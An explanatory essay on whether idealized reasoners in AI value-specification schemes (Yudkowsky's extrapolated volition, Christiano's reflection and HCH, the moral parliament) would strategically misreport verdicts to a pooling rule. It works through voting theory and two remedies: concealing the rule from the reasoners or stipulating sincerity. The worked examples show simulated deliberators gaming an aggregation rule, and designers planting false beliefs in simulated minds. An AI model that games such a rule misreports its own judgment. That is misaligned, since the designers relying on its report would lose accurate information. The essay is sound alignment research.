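# Hiding the Pooling Rule from Idealized Reasoners or Requiring Them to Be Honest

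## Why would idealized reasoners misreport, and what are the two remedies?

Idealization defines good values or good decisions as those a person would arrive at with more information, time and calm, and more consistent views, than real life allows. Philosophers have long offered such definitions of what is good for a person. Writers on AI safety took up the idea because nobody has managed to write human values down directly in a form that a machine could safely follow. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes the approach of that name as an attempt to specify an AI system's values indirectly, for instance as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

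An idealized reasoner is the imagined or simulated person who does the deliberating, and the verdict is what that person actually concludes. A proposal that relies on one reasoner can use the verdict directly. A proposal that relies on several needs a pooling rule, a function that combines their verdicts into one result, because they may still disagree after long reflection. Averaging and majority voting are examples of pooling rules.

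A pooling rule combines the reports that reasoners submit, and a reasoner's report may differ from their verdict. A report that matches the verdict is sincere, and any other report is a misreport. A reasoner who knows how the reports combine can consider which report would bring the result closest to their verdict, and that report is often different from the verdict itself. Misreporting need not be selfish. Suppose someone has concluded, after very long and careful thought, that a project deserves nine-tenths of a budget, and sees that the average will be far lower. Their conclusion gives them a reason to overstate, and the more seriously they take it, the stronger that reason is. The rule would then pool bargaining positions instead of the considered judgments its designers wanted.

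### What Yudkowsky and Christiano specify

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should begin by working out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. In harder cases, the AI would model each mind in as much detail as it needs and estimate what that person would think after gaining new knowledge, reflecting for a year or maturing for fifty. Yudkowsky does not want the AI to extrapolate the person each of us would become alone in a padded cell, so the extrapolation has to include people's influence on one another.

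To combine people's extrapolated volitions, Yudkowsky looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement that strong disagreement does not offset. He says this is not a simple majority vote. How strongly people feel and how settled their philosophy is both count, so a muddled preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent. Steering the future into a narrow range requires more consensus than ruling a narrow range out. Later in the essay, he partly withdraws these rules. He comes to see them as features of a world that people might choose to live in, and he wants a strong enough win to be able to rewrite the whole initial process, including how it combines people.

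That last feature affects what the deliberators know. Yudkowsky doesn't specify whether the extrapolated people know their role or how their wishes combine. But he wants to ask them how they would want a volition to be extrapolated, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer that without thinking about pooling rules. He also considers the possibility that 80 percent of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, and he declines to rule it out in advance. Those voters would be selfish, but they would vote exactly as they wish. Yudkowsky does not discuss in the essay extrapolated people who submit something other than what they conclude.

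Yudkowsky comes near the subject once, in 2004, when he writes about his living self. He would enjoy knowing that the extrapolation took his personal choices into account, but not in any way he could understand well enough to be tempted to manipulate his extrapolated vote. This implies that ignorance of the mechanism protects against manipulation, but Yudkowsky applies the idea only to the person whose volition the AI extrapolates and not to the extrapolated selves.

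In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. According to the blog essay *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the scheme starts with a mathematical model of a single human brain in a specified environment. The aim is to obtain a utility function (a scale that rates outcomes) for AI systems to follow.

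Christiano expected a person in that environment, with unlimited computing power, to realize early on that the situation was hypothetical. He also thought the person would probably share the work with a community of simulated copies of themself or of other people. Several minds may well contribute in that case, but they would combine their contributions inside the simulation, by whatever procedure they settle on. A reasoner who has worked out that the situation is hypothetical has also made a good start on working out its purpose.

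The same structure appears in compact form in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control. He defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge that world to be after "an idealized process of reflection". He then suggests applying the definition to actions instead of worlds:

U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after idealized reflection.

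An AI would choose the action with the highest expected value of U′, and so would act sensibly while uncertain what the reflection would conclude. The "I" in the definition is one person, and Christiano does not discuss how to combine several people's ratings or whether the person reflecting knows that an AI will act on the rating. If a designer averaged the ratings of many reflecting people on a scale from 0 to 100, a person who mildly preferred one action to another could rate the first at 100 and the second at 0, and so have more influence than someone who honestly rated them at 60 and 55.

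Christiano's other well-known construction is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person named Hugh answers a question with the help of a machine, which answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult a further copy, and so on without limit. Asked what share of a budget a project should receive, Hugh might ask the machine what the project would cost and what good it would do, then base his answer on the replies. Each copy can divide its own question in the same way, so no copy has to think for long. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano calls this the best precisely specified model he has of a human's enlightened judgment. It is an open question whether many short consultations amount to one person thinking for a long time.

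HCH consists of many copies of one person, Hugh, who all start from the same values. Each copy uses ordinary judgment to combine the answers it receives. The definition includes no vote among rival views and no rule for pooling Hugh's answer with anyone else's, and it doesn't specify what Hugh believes about where his answer will go. To use HCH for a group, a designer would have to run it separately for each member and then add a pooling rule, which would introduce the incentive to misreport.

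### Three reasoners and a budget

A small example shows the incentive to misreport. Idealized reasoners A, B and C must settle what percentage of a budget should go to a project. After reflection, A's verdict is 40, B's is 50 and C's is 90. Each wants the result to be as close as possible to their own verdict. Each may report any number from 0 to 100, and the pooling rule is the mean of the reports.

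If all three report sincerely, the result is (40 + 50 + 90) / 3 = 60. Each of them can move the result closer to their own verdict by changing only their own report. If the other two reports add up to S, a reasoner with verdict v brings the result exactly to v by reporting 3v − S. If that number is outside the permitted range, the best available report is the nearer end of the range. For A, the formula gives 120 − 140 = −20, so A reports 0 and the result drops from 60 to about 46.7. For B, it gives 150 − 130 = 20, which brings the result to exactly 50. For C, it gives 270 − 90 = 180, so C reports 100 and raises the result to about 63.3.

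Those are changes by one reasoner at a time, but all the reasoners may be changing their reports at once. They stop when the reports are 0, 50 and 100, which give a result of 50.

| Reasoner | Verdict | Report in equilibrium | Distance from result if all are sincere (60) | Distance from result in equilibrium (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 100 | 30 | 40 |

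These reports form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no one can get a better result by changing only their own report. A wants a lower result, 40, but is already reporting 0, so any change would raise it. C wants a higher result, 90, but is already reporting 100, so any change would lower it. B already has the result B wants. C is worse off than if everyone had reported honestly, but if C alone went back to the honest report of 90, the result would fall further, to about 46.7.

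There is no other equilibrium. If the mean were above 50, A and B would both want it lower and would report 0, so it could not exceed 33.3. If it were below 50, B and C would both want it higher and would report 100, so it could not fall below 66.7.

B reports honestly here only because B's verdict happens to be 50. Had it been 45, B would have had to report 35 to get that result, with A still at 0 and C still at 100. The outcome is also less sensitive to C's verdict than it would be under sincere averaging. If C had concluded 55 instead of 90, sincere averaging would have given 48.3 instead of 60, but the equilibrium result is 50 either way because C reports 100 in both cases. A designer who chose the mean so that every verdict would count according to its size has, in effect, lost that property.

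### Why not choose a better rule?

The obvious response is to replace the mean with a rule under which no one can ever gain by misreporting. Such a rule is strategy-proof. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that in the general case there are almost none. Their theorem concerns rules that take in each reasoner's ranking of the options and put out a winner, under these conditions:

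- At least three different options are capable of winning.
- Each reasoner may hold any ranking of the options whatever.
- For every combination of reported rankings the rule selects exactly one option, without any use of chance.

A strategy-proof rule that meets these conditions must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed reasoner always gets their favourite among the options that can win, whatever the others report.

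Suppose nine reasoners choose among X, Y and Z, and the option with the most first places wins. Four rank X above Y above Z, three rank Y above X above Z, and two rank Z above Y above X. If everyone reports sincerely, X wins with four first places. But the two who favour Z prefer Y to X, and if they put Y first, Y wins with five. A different counting method could remove this opportunity to gain by misreporting, but the theorem implies that, unless the method is dictatorial, another exists for some other set of rankings. The theorem does not establish how often such opportunities arise, and it does not apply when there are only two options. In that case majority voting is strategy-proof, meaning that a reasoner has nothing to gain by voting for the less preferred option.

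Relaxing a condition, for example by restricting the preferences that reasoners may have, allows other rules. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each reasoner has one best point and likes results less the further they lie from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and A, B and C have them. With an odd number of reasoners, the median, which is the middle report when the reports are put in order, is then strategy-proof. Sincere reports of 40, 50 and 90 give a median of 50. A wants a lower result, but any report below 50 leaves the median at 50, and a report above 50 can only raise it. The same holds in reverse for C, and B already has 50. In general, a reasoner can move the median only by reporting a value on the other side of it, which moves the result away from what the reasoner wants.

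In this example, the median of honest reports is 50, the same result the mean gives after everyone has exaggerated, and it loses the same information. C's verdict could be 51 or 100 and the median would not change. Yudkowsky wanted the strong preference of a tenth of humanity to be able to outweigh the weak preference of more than half, and a median of best points cannot do that because it ignores how strong preferences are. The median is also worse for someone far from the middle. C's verdict is 40 away from the result, compared with 30 under a sincere mean.

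Another drawback is that many questions do not fit the restriction on preferences. Suppose C believes that any spending short of 90 percent is wasted, so that C's second choice is to spend as little as possible. C then prefers 40 to 50, and can get 40 by reporting 0, which makes A's 40 the middle report. Questions with several dimensions raise another difficulty. If three reasoners each want the entire budget to go to a different one of three projects, and the rule takes the median for each project separately, every median is zero and the whole budget goes unspent. And the answers to the questions that Yudkowsky wants to put to extrapolated humanity, such as what code an AI should run, cannot be ordered along a line.

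The other remedy is random dictatorship, in which a lottery draws one report, with equal probability for each reasoner, and that report becomes the result. A's report matters only if it is drawn, and in that case A wants the result to be 40, so A should report 40. This reasoning needs no assumption about the shape of anyone's preferences. When the reasoners name options instead of figures, the same procedure is proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with probability equal to its share of the votes.

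In the budget example, the lottery yields 40, 50 or 90 with probability one-third each. The expected result is 60, the same as the sincere mean, but the actual result is never 60, and A has a one-in-three chance of having to live with 90. B does worse than under a sincere mean even if it is risk-neutral, because its expected distance from the result is about 16.7 instead of 10. A compromise that every reasoner ranks second has no chance of winning, since nobody names it. In a large population, there is also some chance, however small, that a single monstrous verdict decides the result for everyone. Refining the lottery does not avoid these problems. Gibbard showed in 1977 that, with at least three options and unrestricted rankings, a strategy-proof lottery that never selects an option everyone ranks below some other one must be a random dictatorship, though it may give some reasoners a larger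 chance than others.

A designer can therefore make a rule strategy-proof, but only by sacrificing something else. The sacrifice may well be worthwhile when the rule chooses a single quantity and preferences are single-peaked. It looks large when the rule chooses a civilization's values, and if the designer won't make it, reasoners will sometimes gain by misreporting.

### Why better reasoning does not help

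One might hope that idealization itself would solve the problem, since people who are calm, well informed and consistent seem unlikely to play such games. But more information and more time improve a reasoner's choice of means as well as the choice of ends. In the budget example, patient deduction is enough to carry A, B and C from sincerity to the equilibrium without a single round of trial and error. They need to know the rule and one another's verdicts, and each must know that the others are reasoning in the same way:

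1. Even if A and B both reported 100, C's best report would be 70. So C will never report less than 70.
2. Knowing this, A will never report more than 50, and B will never report more than 80.
3. The reports of A and B therefore add up to at most 130, and against any such total C's best report is 100.
4. With C at 100, A will report at most 20. B then faces a total of between 100 and 120 from the other two, and will report between 30 and 50.
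5. A now faces a total of at least 130, and does best to report 0. That leaves B to report 50.

An idealized reasoner has the time and clarity to go through all five steps, whereas a hurried person would probably stop after the first or never take it. Christiano sets a related requirement in his essay on decision theory. For people to rate actions well, the idealized process of reflection must be powerful enough to understand the consequences of each possible action. Submitting a report is also an action, and a reasoner who can work out the consequences of policies can presumably do the same for reporting a particular number.

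There are three replies to this, each with some merit. The first is that idealized reasoners may agree. If A, B and C all concluded 55, everyone would report 55 and the pooling rule would hardly matter. Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect some convergence, since many disagreements rest on factual errors or on poor solutions that better thinking would improve. But he does not claim that agreement will be complete, and partial agreement helps less than one might expect. If the verdicts are 50, 52 and 60, the equilibrium reports are 0, 56 and 100. The result shifts less than before, from 54 to 52, but A and C still exaggerate as far as the scale allows.

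Idealized reasoners may not need to report their verdicts. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that looks inside Fred's mind, finds that he wants to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, and sets aside the public-spirited justification Fred gives. A system able to do this could read a verdict directly instead of relying on a report. Yudkowsky also leaves open whether the extrapolation would include anything like individual voting. But the incentive to misreport returns wherever the design asks a simulated person to deliberate and then takes their answer, as happens with both HCH and Christiano's reflecting individual.

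More information, time, calm and consistency would not necessarily make people honest. A consistent person may think that reporting a false number is a small wrong compared with the good the project would do. Many of us wish we were more honest, so extrapolating us toward the people we wish we were might make us more honest. But to make honesty dependable, the designers have to require it in the specification, which is one of the two remedies.

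### The two remedies

Both remedies keep the pooling rule that the designer prefers, whether or not it is strategy-proof, and change something about the reasoners.

To conceal the pooling rule, the designer either leaves the reasoners ignorant of it or gives them a false belief about it. A can work out that 0 is the best report only if A knows that the rule is the mean. If A thinks the rule might be the mean, the median or a random dictatorship, the best report depends on how likely A thinks each one is. These three rules form A's uncertainty set, the set of pooling rules that a reasoner thinks might be in use. The designer might instead tell A that a random dictatorship is in use, and then average the reports anyway. As long as A believed this, A's best report would be 40. The moral parliament, an imagined assembly of delegates for rival ethical theories, also depends on giving the reasoners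 a false belief about the rule.

Requiring sincerity changes what the reasoners do with their beliefs. The designer specifies that an idealized reasoner reports sincerely, as well as being informed and calm. A may know that the rule is the mean and that reporting 0 would lower the result from 60 to about 46.7, but A still reports 40, so the designer doesn't need to hide anything. However, the specification now describes someone who will forgo a result they believe is better, and the actual person whose judgment the designer set out to idealize may not be like that.

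Reasoners who don't know the pooling rule, but know that some function will combine their report with others, have a reason to speculate about the function and to hedge. A reasoner who doesn't know about the pooling at all, and believes that their own report will settle the matter, has no such reason. For A, on that belief, 40 is the best thing to report. Hiding the pooling therefore removes the incentive more completely than hiding only the rule, but it requires deceiving reasoners about much more: what the exercise is for, who else is taking part, and what will happen to their answer. That deception fits fairly easily into a scheme that begins with one brain in a simulated environment, but less easily into Yudkowsky's, where people grow up farther together and may be asked to redesign the process that combines them. They could hardly redesign a process they didn't know existed, though they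 could perhaps argue with one another for years without learning that anyone would pool their conclusions.

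## How does the moral parliament conceal its voting rule?

The clearest published case of a concealed pooling rule comes from work on moral uncertainty, the situation of someone who does not know which ethical theory is correct. *Moral uncertainty*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), suggests that such a person imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives to its being true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the result. Bostrom, who was developing the idea with his colleague Toby Ord, called it a kind of metaphor that was not yet fully specified. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) later worked it out in more detail.

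The main rival approach scores every option under every theory, weights the scores by credence and adds them up. If one theory's scores are enormous, they can determine the result even for someone who barely believes that theory. In the parliament, each theory's number of delegates depends only on its credence, and a delegate gains no extra votes by claiming that more is at stake.

Newberry and Ord illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing her dinner. Her parliament has 100 delegates, allotted according to her credences. Forty hold that only human welfare counts and favour the pork pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Thirty also count the welfare of vertebrates, but not of clams, and favour linguine with clams. Ten count the welfare of all animals and favour lentil curry. The last twenty hold that eating pork is forbidden, so either of the other dishes satisfies them.

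If the option with the most votes wins, any bloc with more than half the delegates can ignore everyone else. Newberry and Ord therefore suggest proportional chances voting, a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They avoid the name "random dictatorship" because their delegates negotiate first and may then vote for a compromise.

The delegates bargain and vote believing that the lottery will decide the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom calls this an "extra trick." He says the belief removes the 50 percent threshold that would give a majority bloc absolute power, so minorities have something to bargain with. Choosing the option with the most votes, he says, avoids a real lottery, which would sometimes select an option that almost nobody supports.

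### Two blocs and a compromise

Suppose 60 of the 100 delegates want X and 40 want Y. Each bloc values its favourite at 1 and the other bloc's favourite at 0, and both value a compromise, Z, at 0.8. If the delegates know that the option with the most votes wins, the larger bloc votes for X and gets 1. The smaller bloc has nothing to offer the larger one in return for voting for Z.

The blocs believe a lottery will decide the vote. If each votes for its favourite, X has a 60 percent chance of winning and Y has a 40 percent chance, so the larger bloc has an expected value of 0.6 and the smaller 0.4. Both do better if everyone votes for Z, which gives each bloc 0.8 for certain. Z then has all 100 votes, so it also wins the real count.

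But the agreement has to bind them. This table gives what each bloc expects under the believed lottery, with the larger bloc's figure first:

| | Smaller bloc votes Y | Smaller bloc votes Z |
|---|---|---|
| Larger bloc votes X | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.92 and 0.32 |
| Larger bloc votes Z | 0.48 and 0.88 | 0.80 and 0.80 |

If the smaller bloc keeps its promise and votes for Z, the larger bloc can expect 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 by going back to X, compared with 0.8 if it keeps its own promise. The smaller bloc can likewise expect 0.88 by voting for Y while the larger bloc votes for Z. Each bloc does better by voting for its favourite whatever the other does, so without a way to enforce the deal they end up back at 0.6 and 0.4. Newberry and Ord describe delegates forming deals to vote for a compromise, but they do not say what would hold the delegates to them.

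The usual weakness of a random dictatorship is that nobody has a reason to name a compromise. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) proposes making support conditional, so that a voter's approval of a compromise takes effect only if enough other voters also approve of it.

*Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) presents an earlier and simpler version, using an example in which six of ten people favour A, four favour B, and all of them like C almost as much as their favourite. Each voter fills in a consensus ballot and a fall-back ballot. If every consensus ballot names the same option, that option wins. Otherwise, a randomly drawn fall-back ballot decides. Under this rule, a larger bloc that withdraws its support for Z also cancels everyone else's, so it expects 0.6 instead of 0.92 and has no reason to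 withdraw. One stubborn voter can block the consensus, which is a serious weakness with 100 delegates. Heitzig and Simmons also offer variants for large groups.

These voters know exactly how the rule works, so the compromise does not depend on deceiving anyone. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, reaches a similar position by another route. She leaves out the voting and models the parliament as a bargain that maximizes

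∏ (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(d))^aᵢ

where uᵢ(x) is the value of option x according to theory i, aᵢ is the credence in that theory, and d is what happens if bargaining fails. For d she uses a real lottery in which each option's chance equals the credence that it is best. In the two-bloc example, Z improves on that lottery by 0.2 for the larger bloc and 0.4 for the smaller. No mixture of Z with X or Y gives a higher product, so Greaves's version selects Z outright.

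### What the minority actually gets

A real lottery, then, would already give the smaller bloc its bargaining power. The deception avoids the loss in satisfaction from holding the lottery when bargaining fails. In *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, Heitzig and Simmons (2020) simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions, which gives some idea of the size of that loss. On a scale where 0 is a voter's least preferred option and 100 their favourite, average satisfaction was about 67 when the option with the most votes won and about 57 when a random ballot decided. The preferences were artificial, and binding deals would probably narrow the gap, but a loss of that order is worth avoiding.

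The minority bears the disadvantage of this arrangement, because the larger bloc wins whenever there is no deal. Greaves considers someone with 90 percent credence that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10 percent credence that it is seriously wrong. With only those two options, no compromise is possible, and her model recommends eating meat with 90 percent probability. In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates would expect the same odds, but the person would eat meat every time. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that a small minority could never get its way on a yes-or-no question, though it would not know that.

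Bostrom expects minorities to do better by trading across several questions. In his example, someone has 90 percent credence in egoism and 10 percent in total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total happiness. He thinks they would live selfishly but might give part of their income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival. To illustrate the trade, suppose the delegates face two questions, how to live day to day and whether to donate. The egoists rate the importance of the first at 9 and the second at 1, and the utilitarians do the reverse.

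The ten utilitarians offer to vote with the egoists on daily life, from which the egoists expect to gain 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. In return, 30 egoists agree to vote for the donation, from which the egoists expect to lose 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The utilitarians expect to gain 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 and lose only 0.1. But the donation gets 40 votes against 60 and fails. If 50 egoists had switched, the donation would have passed, and the egoists would still have expected to gain. So the 50 percent threshold that Bostrom wanted to eliminate still determines what the utilitarians get, and neither side knows that they need to reach it.

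Kira's dinner has a similar problem. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly choose lentil curry, since nobody strongly objects to it. But curry is the last choice of the forty human-welfare delegates, who would therefore prefer any lottery that gave the other dishes a chance. Even if they care little about one dinner, they have no reason to accept curry unless they get something in return on another question, so without a deal they vote for the pork pie. If more than ten of the twenty delegates who forbid pork then choose curry over linguine, neither dish reaches forty votes and the pork pie wins, although sixty delegates object to it. Those sixty would unite behind one alternative if they knew the real rule, but they see no point in doing so because they believe in the lottery, which gives the pork pie a 40 percent chance however they divide their votes.

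The believed lottery can also give a minority too much power. Suppose one delegate in 100 sincerely favours an option that the other 99 value at −100, and that those 99 agree on an option they value at 1. The 99 expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the lottery, so they would accept an outcome worth nothing to them in exchange for the lone delegate's vote. That vote would be harmless in the real count. Bostrom wants to stipulate that delegates do not blackmail anyone, but this delegate is not making a threat and would be voting as they prefer.

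### Stipulated ignorance and misreporting

Newberry and Ord admit that in a real parliament the deception would be obvious to the delegates, at least over time. Delegates would almost certainly notice that the largest bloc had won every vote for years. But in the moral parliament, Newberry and Ord write, "we are free to stipulate their ignorance". In a follow-up comment, Bostrom likewise lists the fake randomization among the things that he and Ord postulate.

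This seems fair for their purpose. Kira knows the real rule and does not have to deceive anybody. She only has to work out what delegates with a certain false belief would do, much as a physics student works out how a ball would roll on a frictionless slope. Stipulating ignorance is harder when an AI system simulates people who think for themselves, because those people must actually be ignorant of the rule and remain so despite anything a capable reasoner might infer during long reflection.

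In a footnote, Newberry and Ord suggest that stipulation could similarly sidestep other problems of voting systems, including the incentive to misreport that Gibbard and Satterthwaite identified. They do not say which false rule the delegates should believe in, but it has to be one that rewards honest reporting. If a designer told the three reasoners in the budget example that the rule was the mean, and then took the median, the concealment would give them a reason to exaggerate, which it was supposed to prevent.

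Proportional chances voting is such a rule for a delegate who acts alone. In the two-bloc example, 100 delegates voting separately would therefore reveal that 60 favour X and 40 favour Y.

Bargaining undoes this, because once the blocs have made a binding deal, all 100 delegates vote for Z and the count no longer shows the split between the 60 and the 40. A vote for Z by someone who prefers X is a misreport, even though everyone has agreed to it. This is not a fault in the moral parliament, because Bostrom and Ord designed the concealment mainly to induce compromise. A designer who wants sincere reports from idealized reasoners can use the same false belief but has to rule out deals. Newberry and Ord also mention that rival approaches to moral uncertainty can be redescribed as parliaments in which delegates may neither make deals nor vote strategically.

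### Three forms of concealment

Concealment can take the form of silence, a false belief or a stipulated inability to ask. The two-bloc example can be used to compare them. Let q be the probability that the larger bloc assigns to the real rule, under which the most votes wins, and suppose it otherwise expects the lottery. If there is no deal, it expects

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4q.

A binding deal on Z gives it 0.8, so it accepts only if q is below one half.

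Silence means that the designer says nothing about the rule and leaves the reasoners to guess q, so whether the larger bloc compromises depends on its guess. Majority voting is familiar and lotteries are rare, so a bloc that knew only that a vote was coming might well put q above one half and refuse to compromise. Some commenters on LessWrong made a related proposal to conceal the agenda instead of the rule, with delegates negotiating behind a veil of ignorance before they learn which decisions the parliament will face.

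A false belief sets q to zero, as in Bostrom's parliament, but the deception can work even if delegates have some doubts. With Z worth 0.8, the larger bloc would still agree to the deal if it saw a 40 percent chance that the lottery was a fiction. If Z were worth only 0.65, a 12.5 percent chance would be enough for the bloc to lose interest. In another example, from the LessWrong thread, the parliament adds dummy bills to a short agenda, and delegates trade votes on them without knowing that nobody will ever carry them out.

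A designer can protect a reasoner's false belief or ignorance about the voting rule by stipulating that the question of how the votes combine never comes up, or that the reasoner cannot pursue it. Newberry and Ord's stipulation has this effect, since it keeps q at zero no matter how many votes the delegates take part in. A LessWrong commenter makes the mechanism more explicit by proposing a kind of amnesia. The parliament would vote in rounds and drop the weakest option each time, so that the opponents of a dish like Kira's pork pie could unite behind whatever remained. In each round, the delegates would forget the earlier ones and believe that this was the only vote on the issue, with a lottery to follow.

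## Does not knowing the rule make people report sincerely?

Stipulating that the reasoners don't know the pooling rule is useful only if it changes what they report. Suppose they know that some rule will pool their reports but don't know which one. Reporting sincerely is then their best choice only if the possible gains from misreporting under some rules don't outweigh the possible losses under others.

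In the budget example, A's verdict is 40. Suppose A thinks the rule is either the mean or the median, and that the other two will report either 50 and 90 or 30 and 90, with equal chance. A chooses between a sincere report of 40 and a report of 0, which was A's best report when A knew the rule was the mean.

| Rule | A's report | Result if the others report 50 and 90 | Result if the others report 30 and 90 | A's expected distance from 40 |
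|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40 | 60 | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| Mean | 0 | 46.7 | 40 | 3.3 |
| Median | 40 | 50 | 40 | 5 |
| Median | 0 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Reporting 0 brings the expected result 13.3 points closer under the mean and takes it 5 points further away under the median. If A gives the mean a probability of p, the misreport pays when

13.3p > 5(1 − p), which means p > 3/11, or about 27 percent.

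So if A thought the two rules were equally likely, A would still report 0. The threshold is well below one half because A would gain more from reporting 0 under the mean than A would lose under the median.

The threshold also depends on A's uncertainty about the other reports, because misreporting can hurt A under the median only if A might be the middle reasoner. If A were sure that the other reports would be 50 and 90, a report of 0 would leave the median at 50, just as a report of 40 does. Even a tiny chance that the rule is the mean would then make A exaggerate.

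In this example, being unsure of the rule doesn't make A exaggerate by a smaller amount, because A's best report is always either 40 or 0. Lowering the report from 40 to 30 risks moving the median away from A's verdict. Below 30, A's report no longer affects the median, so A may as well report 0.

### Three standards for misreporting

The most direct study of this question is by Holliday and Pacuit (2019), in *Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method*. Their voter knows which voting methods are possible, which is the uncertainty set, and also knows how everyone else has voted. The last member of a hiring committee to rank the job candidates might be in that position. A profitable misreport is called a manipulation in voting theory, and they define three kinds:

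- **Sure manipulation:** the misreport gives the voter a better result under every method in the set.
- **Safe manipulation:** the misreport gives a result at least as good under every method, and a better one under at least one of them.
- **Expected manipulation:** given the probabilities of the methods, the misreport is more likely to give a better result than a worse one.

A's report of 0 is neither sure nor safe, since it could pull the median from 40 down to 30. If A required a misreport to be sure or safe, A would report sincerely no matter how likely the mean was. The expected standard depends only on how often a misreport helps or hurts, not on how much. Reporting 0 always helps under the mean and hurts half the time under the median, so by this standard A would misreport if p were above one third.

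One of Holliday and Pacuit's examples shows how uncertainty about the rule can keep a voter sincere. Under the Borda method, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below them. The Hare method, also called instant runoff or single transferable vote, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Five voters rank candidates a, b and c. Voter 1's true order is c, b, a. Of the other four, two rank them a, c, b; one ranks them b, a, c; and one ranks them c, b, a.

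If everyone is sincere, Hare elects a, voter 1's last choice, and Borda elects c, voter 1's favourite. If voter 1 instead submits b, a, c, Hare elects b, whom voter 1 prefers to a, but Borda elects a. Voter 1 would therefore gain from this misreport if they knew the method was Hare, but if they thought it might be Borda, they would risk getting their last choice instead of their favourite.

### What the computer search found

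To learn how common such cases are, Holliday and Pacuit ran a computer search over eleven voting methods. They counted the profiles (combinations of one ranking from each voter) in which at least one voter could gain by misreporting. Because these methods can produce ties, they had to compare sets of winners. In their main figures, a voter gains only if they like every member of the set produced by misreporting at least as much as every member of the original set, and like at least one member of the new set more than some member of the original.

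With three candidates and four voters, some voter can gain by misreporting in 25 percent of profiles under Borda and in 15 percent under Strict Nanson, which repeatedly drops every candidate whose Borda score is below average. If the voters know only that the method is one of these two, no one has a sure manipulation in any profile. Holliday and Pacuit prove that this also holds for three candidates and any larger number of voters.

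However, the result is fragile. With five voters, an optimist who judges a tie by its best member can have a sure manipulation against the same pair. Ranking the expected winner last turns an outright win into a three-way tie. With four candidates and three voters, sure manipulation is possible even under the stricter comparison.

Some elections offer a sure manipulation whatever the uncertainty set. The proof starts from four voters, whose rankings are a, b, c, d; b, d, c, a; and c, a, b, d twice. Every method in the study elects c except the Condorcet method, which declares a tie among all the candidates whenever nobody beats every rival head to head. If the voter who ranks a first submits b, d, c, a instead, all ten methods give a tie between b and c. That voter prefers b to c, so the misreport improves the result for them whichever of the ten is in use. The winners stay the same if we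 add 24 voters, one for each possible ranking of the four candidates, or add a candidate whom everyone ranks last, so similar cases exist in arbitrarily large elections.

Uncertainty can still reduce sure manipulation without eliminating it. With three candidates and seven voters, some voter can gain by misreporting in 29 percent of profiles under plurality, where the candidate with the most first places wins. If voters are unsure whether the method is plurality or Hare, only 9 percent of profiles offer a sure manipulation. But the rate is also 9 percent when voters know the method is Hare, so a designer could get the same protection by announcing Hare and using it. The uncertainty helps only a designer who prefers plurality, and Holliday and Pacuit note that a sophisticated voter might infer that preference.

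The results for safe manipulation are less encouraging. A misreport is safe if it helps under one method and makes no difference under the other, so a pair of methods can combine the opportunities from each. With three candidates and seven voters, voters have a safe manipulation in more profiles when they are unsure whether the method is Borda or Hare than when they know it is Borda or know it is Hare. With six voters, uncertainty between Hare and Coombs, which drops the candidate with the most last places, gives fewer opportunities than either method alone. With seven voters, no pair in the study gives fewer opportunities than either of its methods alone.

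### Which standard would a perfect reasoner use?

The choice of standard matters a great deal because the most impressive result, the fall to zero for Borda and Strict Nanson, concerns only sure manipulation. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that the sure standard suits a voter who has something to lose by misreporting. For example, members of a hiring committee who have discussed the candidates at length may know one another's real opinions well enough to notice an insincere ranking. A voter who has nothing to lose by misreporting and cares only about the result has no reason to wait for certainty, and can rationally accept a small risk of a worse result for a large chance of a better one.

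Suppose voter 1 in the paper's five-voter example values c at 1, b at 0.8 and a at 0, and ties are broken at random. If voter 1 ranks sincerely, a wins under Hare and c wins under Borda. Submitting b, c, a instead makes b win under Hare and produces a three-way tie under Borda, worth 0.6 on average. Voter 1 therefore gains 0.8 under Hare and loses 0.4 under Borda, so the misreport raises expected value whenever the probability of Hare is above one third. At even odds the expected gain is 0.2, but the misreport is neither a sure nor a safe manipulation. It isn't an expected manipulation either, because it is as likely to hurt as to help. A reasoner who maximizes expected value will therefore misreport in some cases that none of the three standards counts as manipulation.

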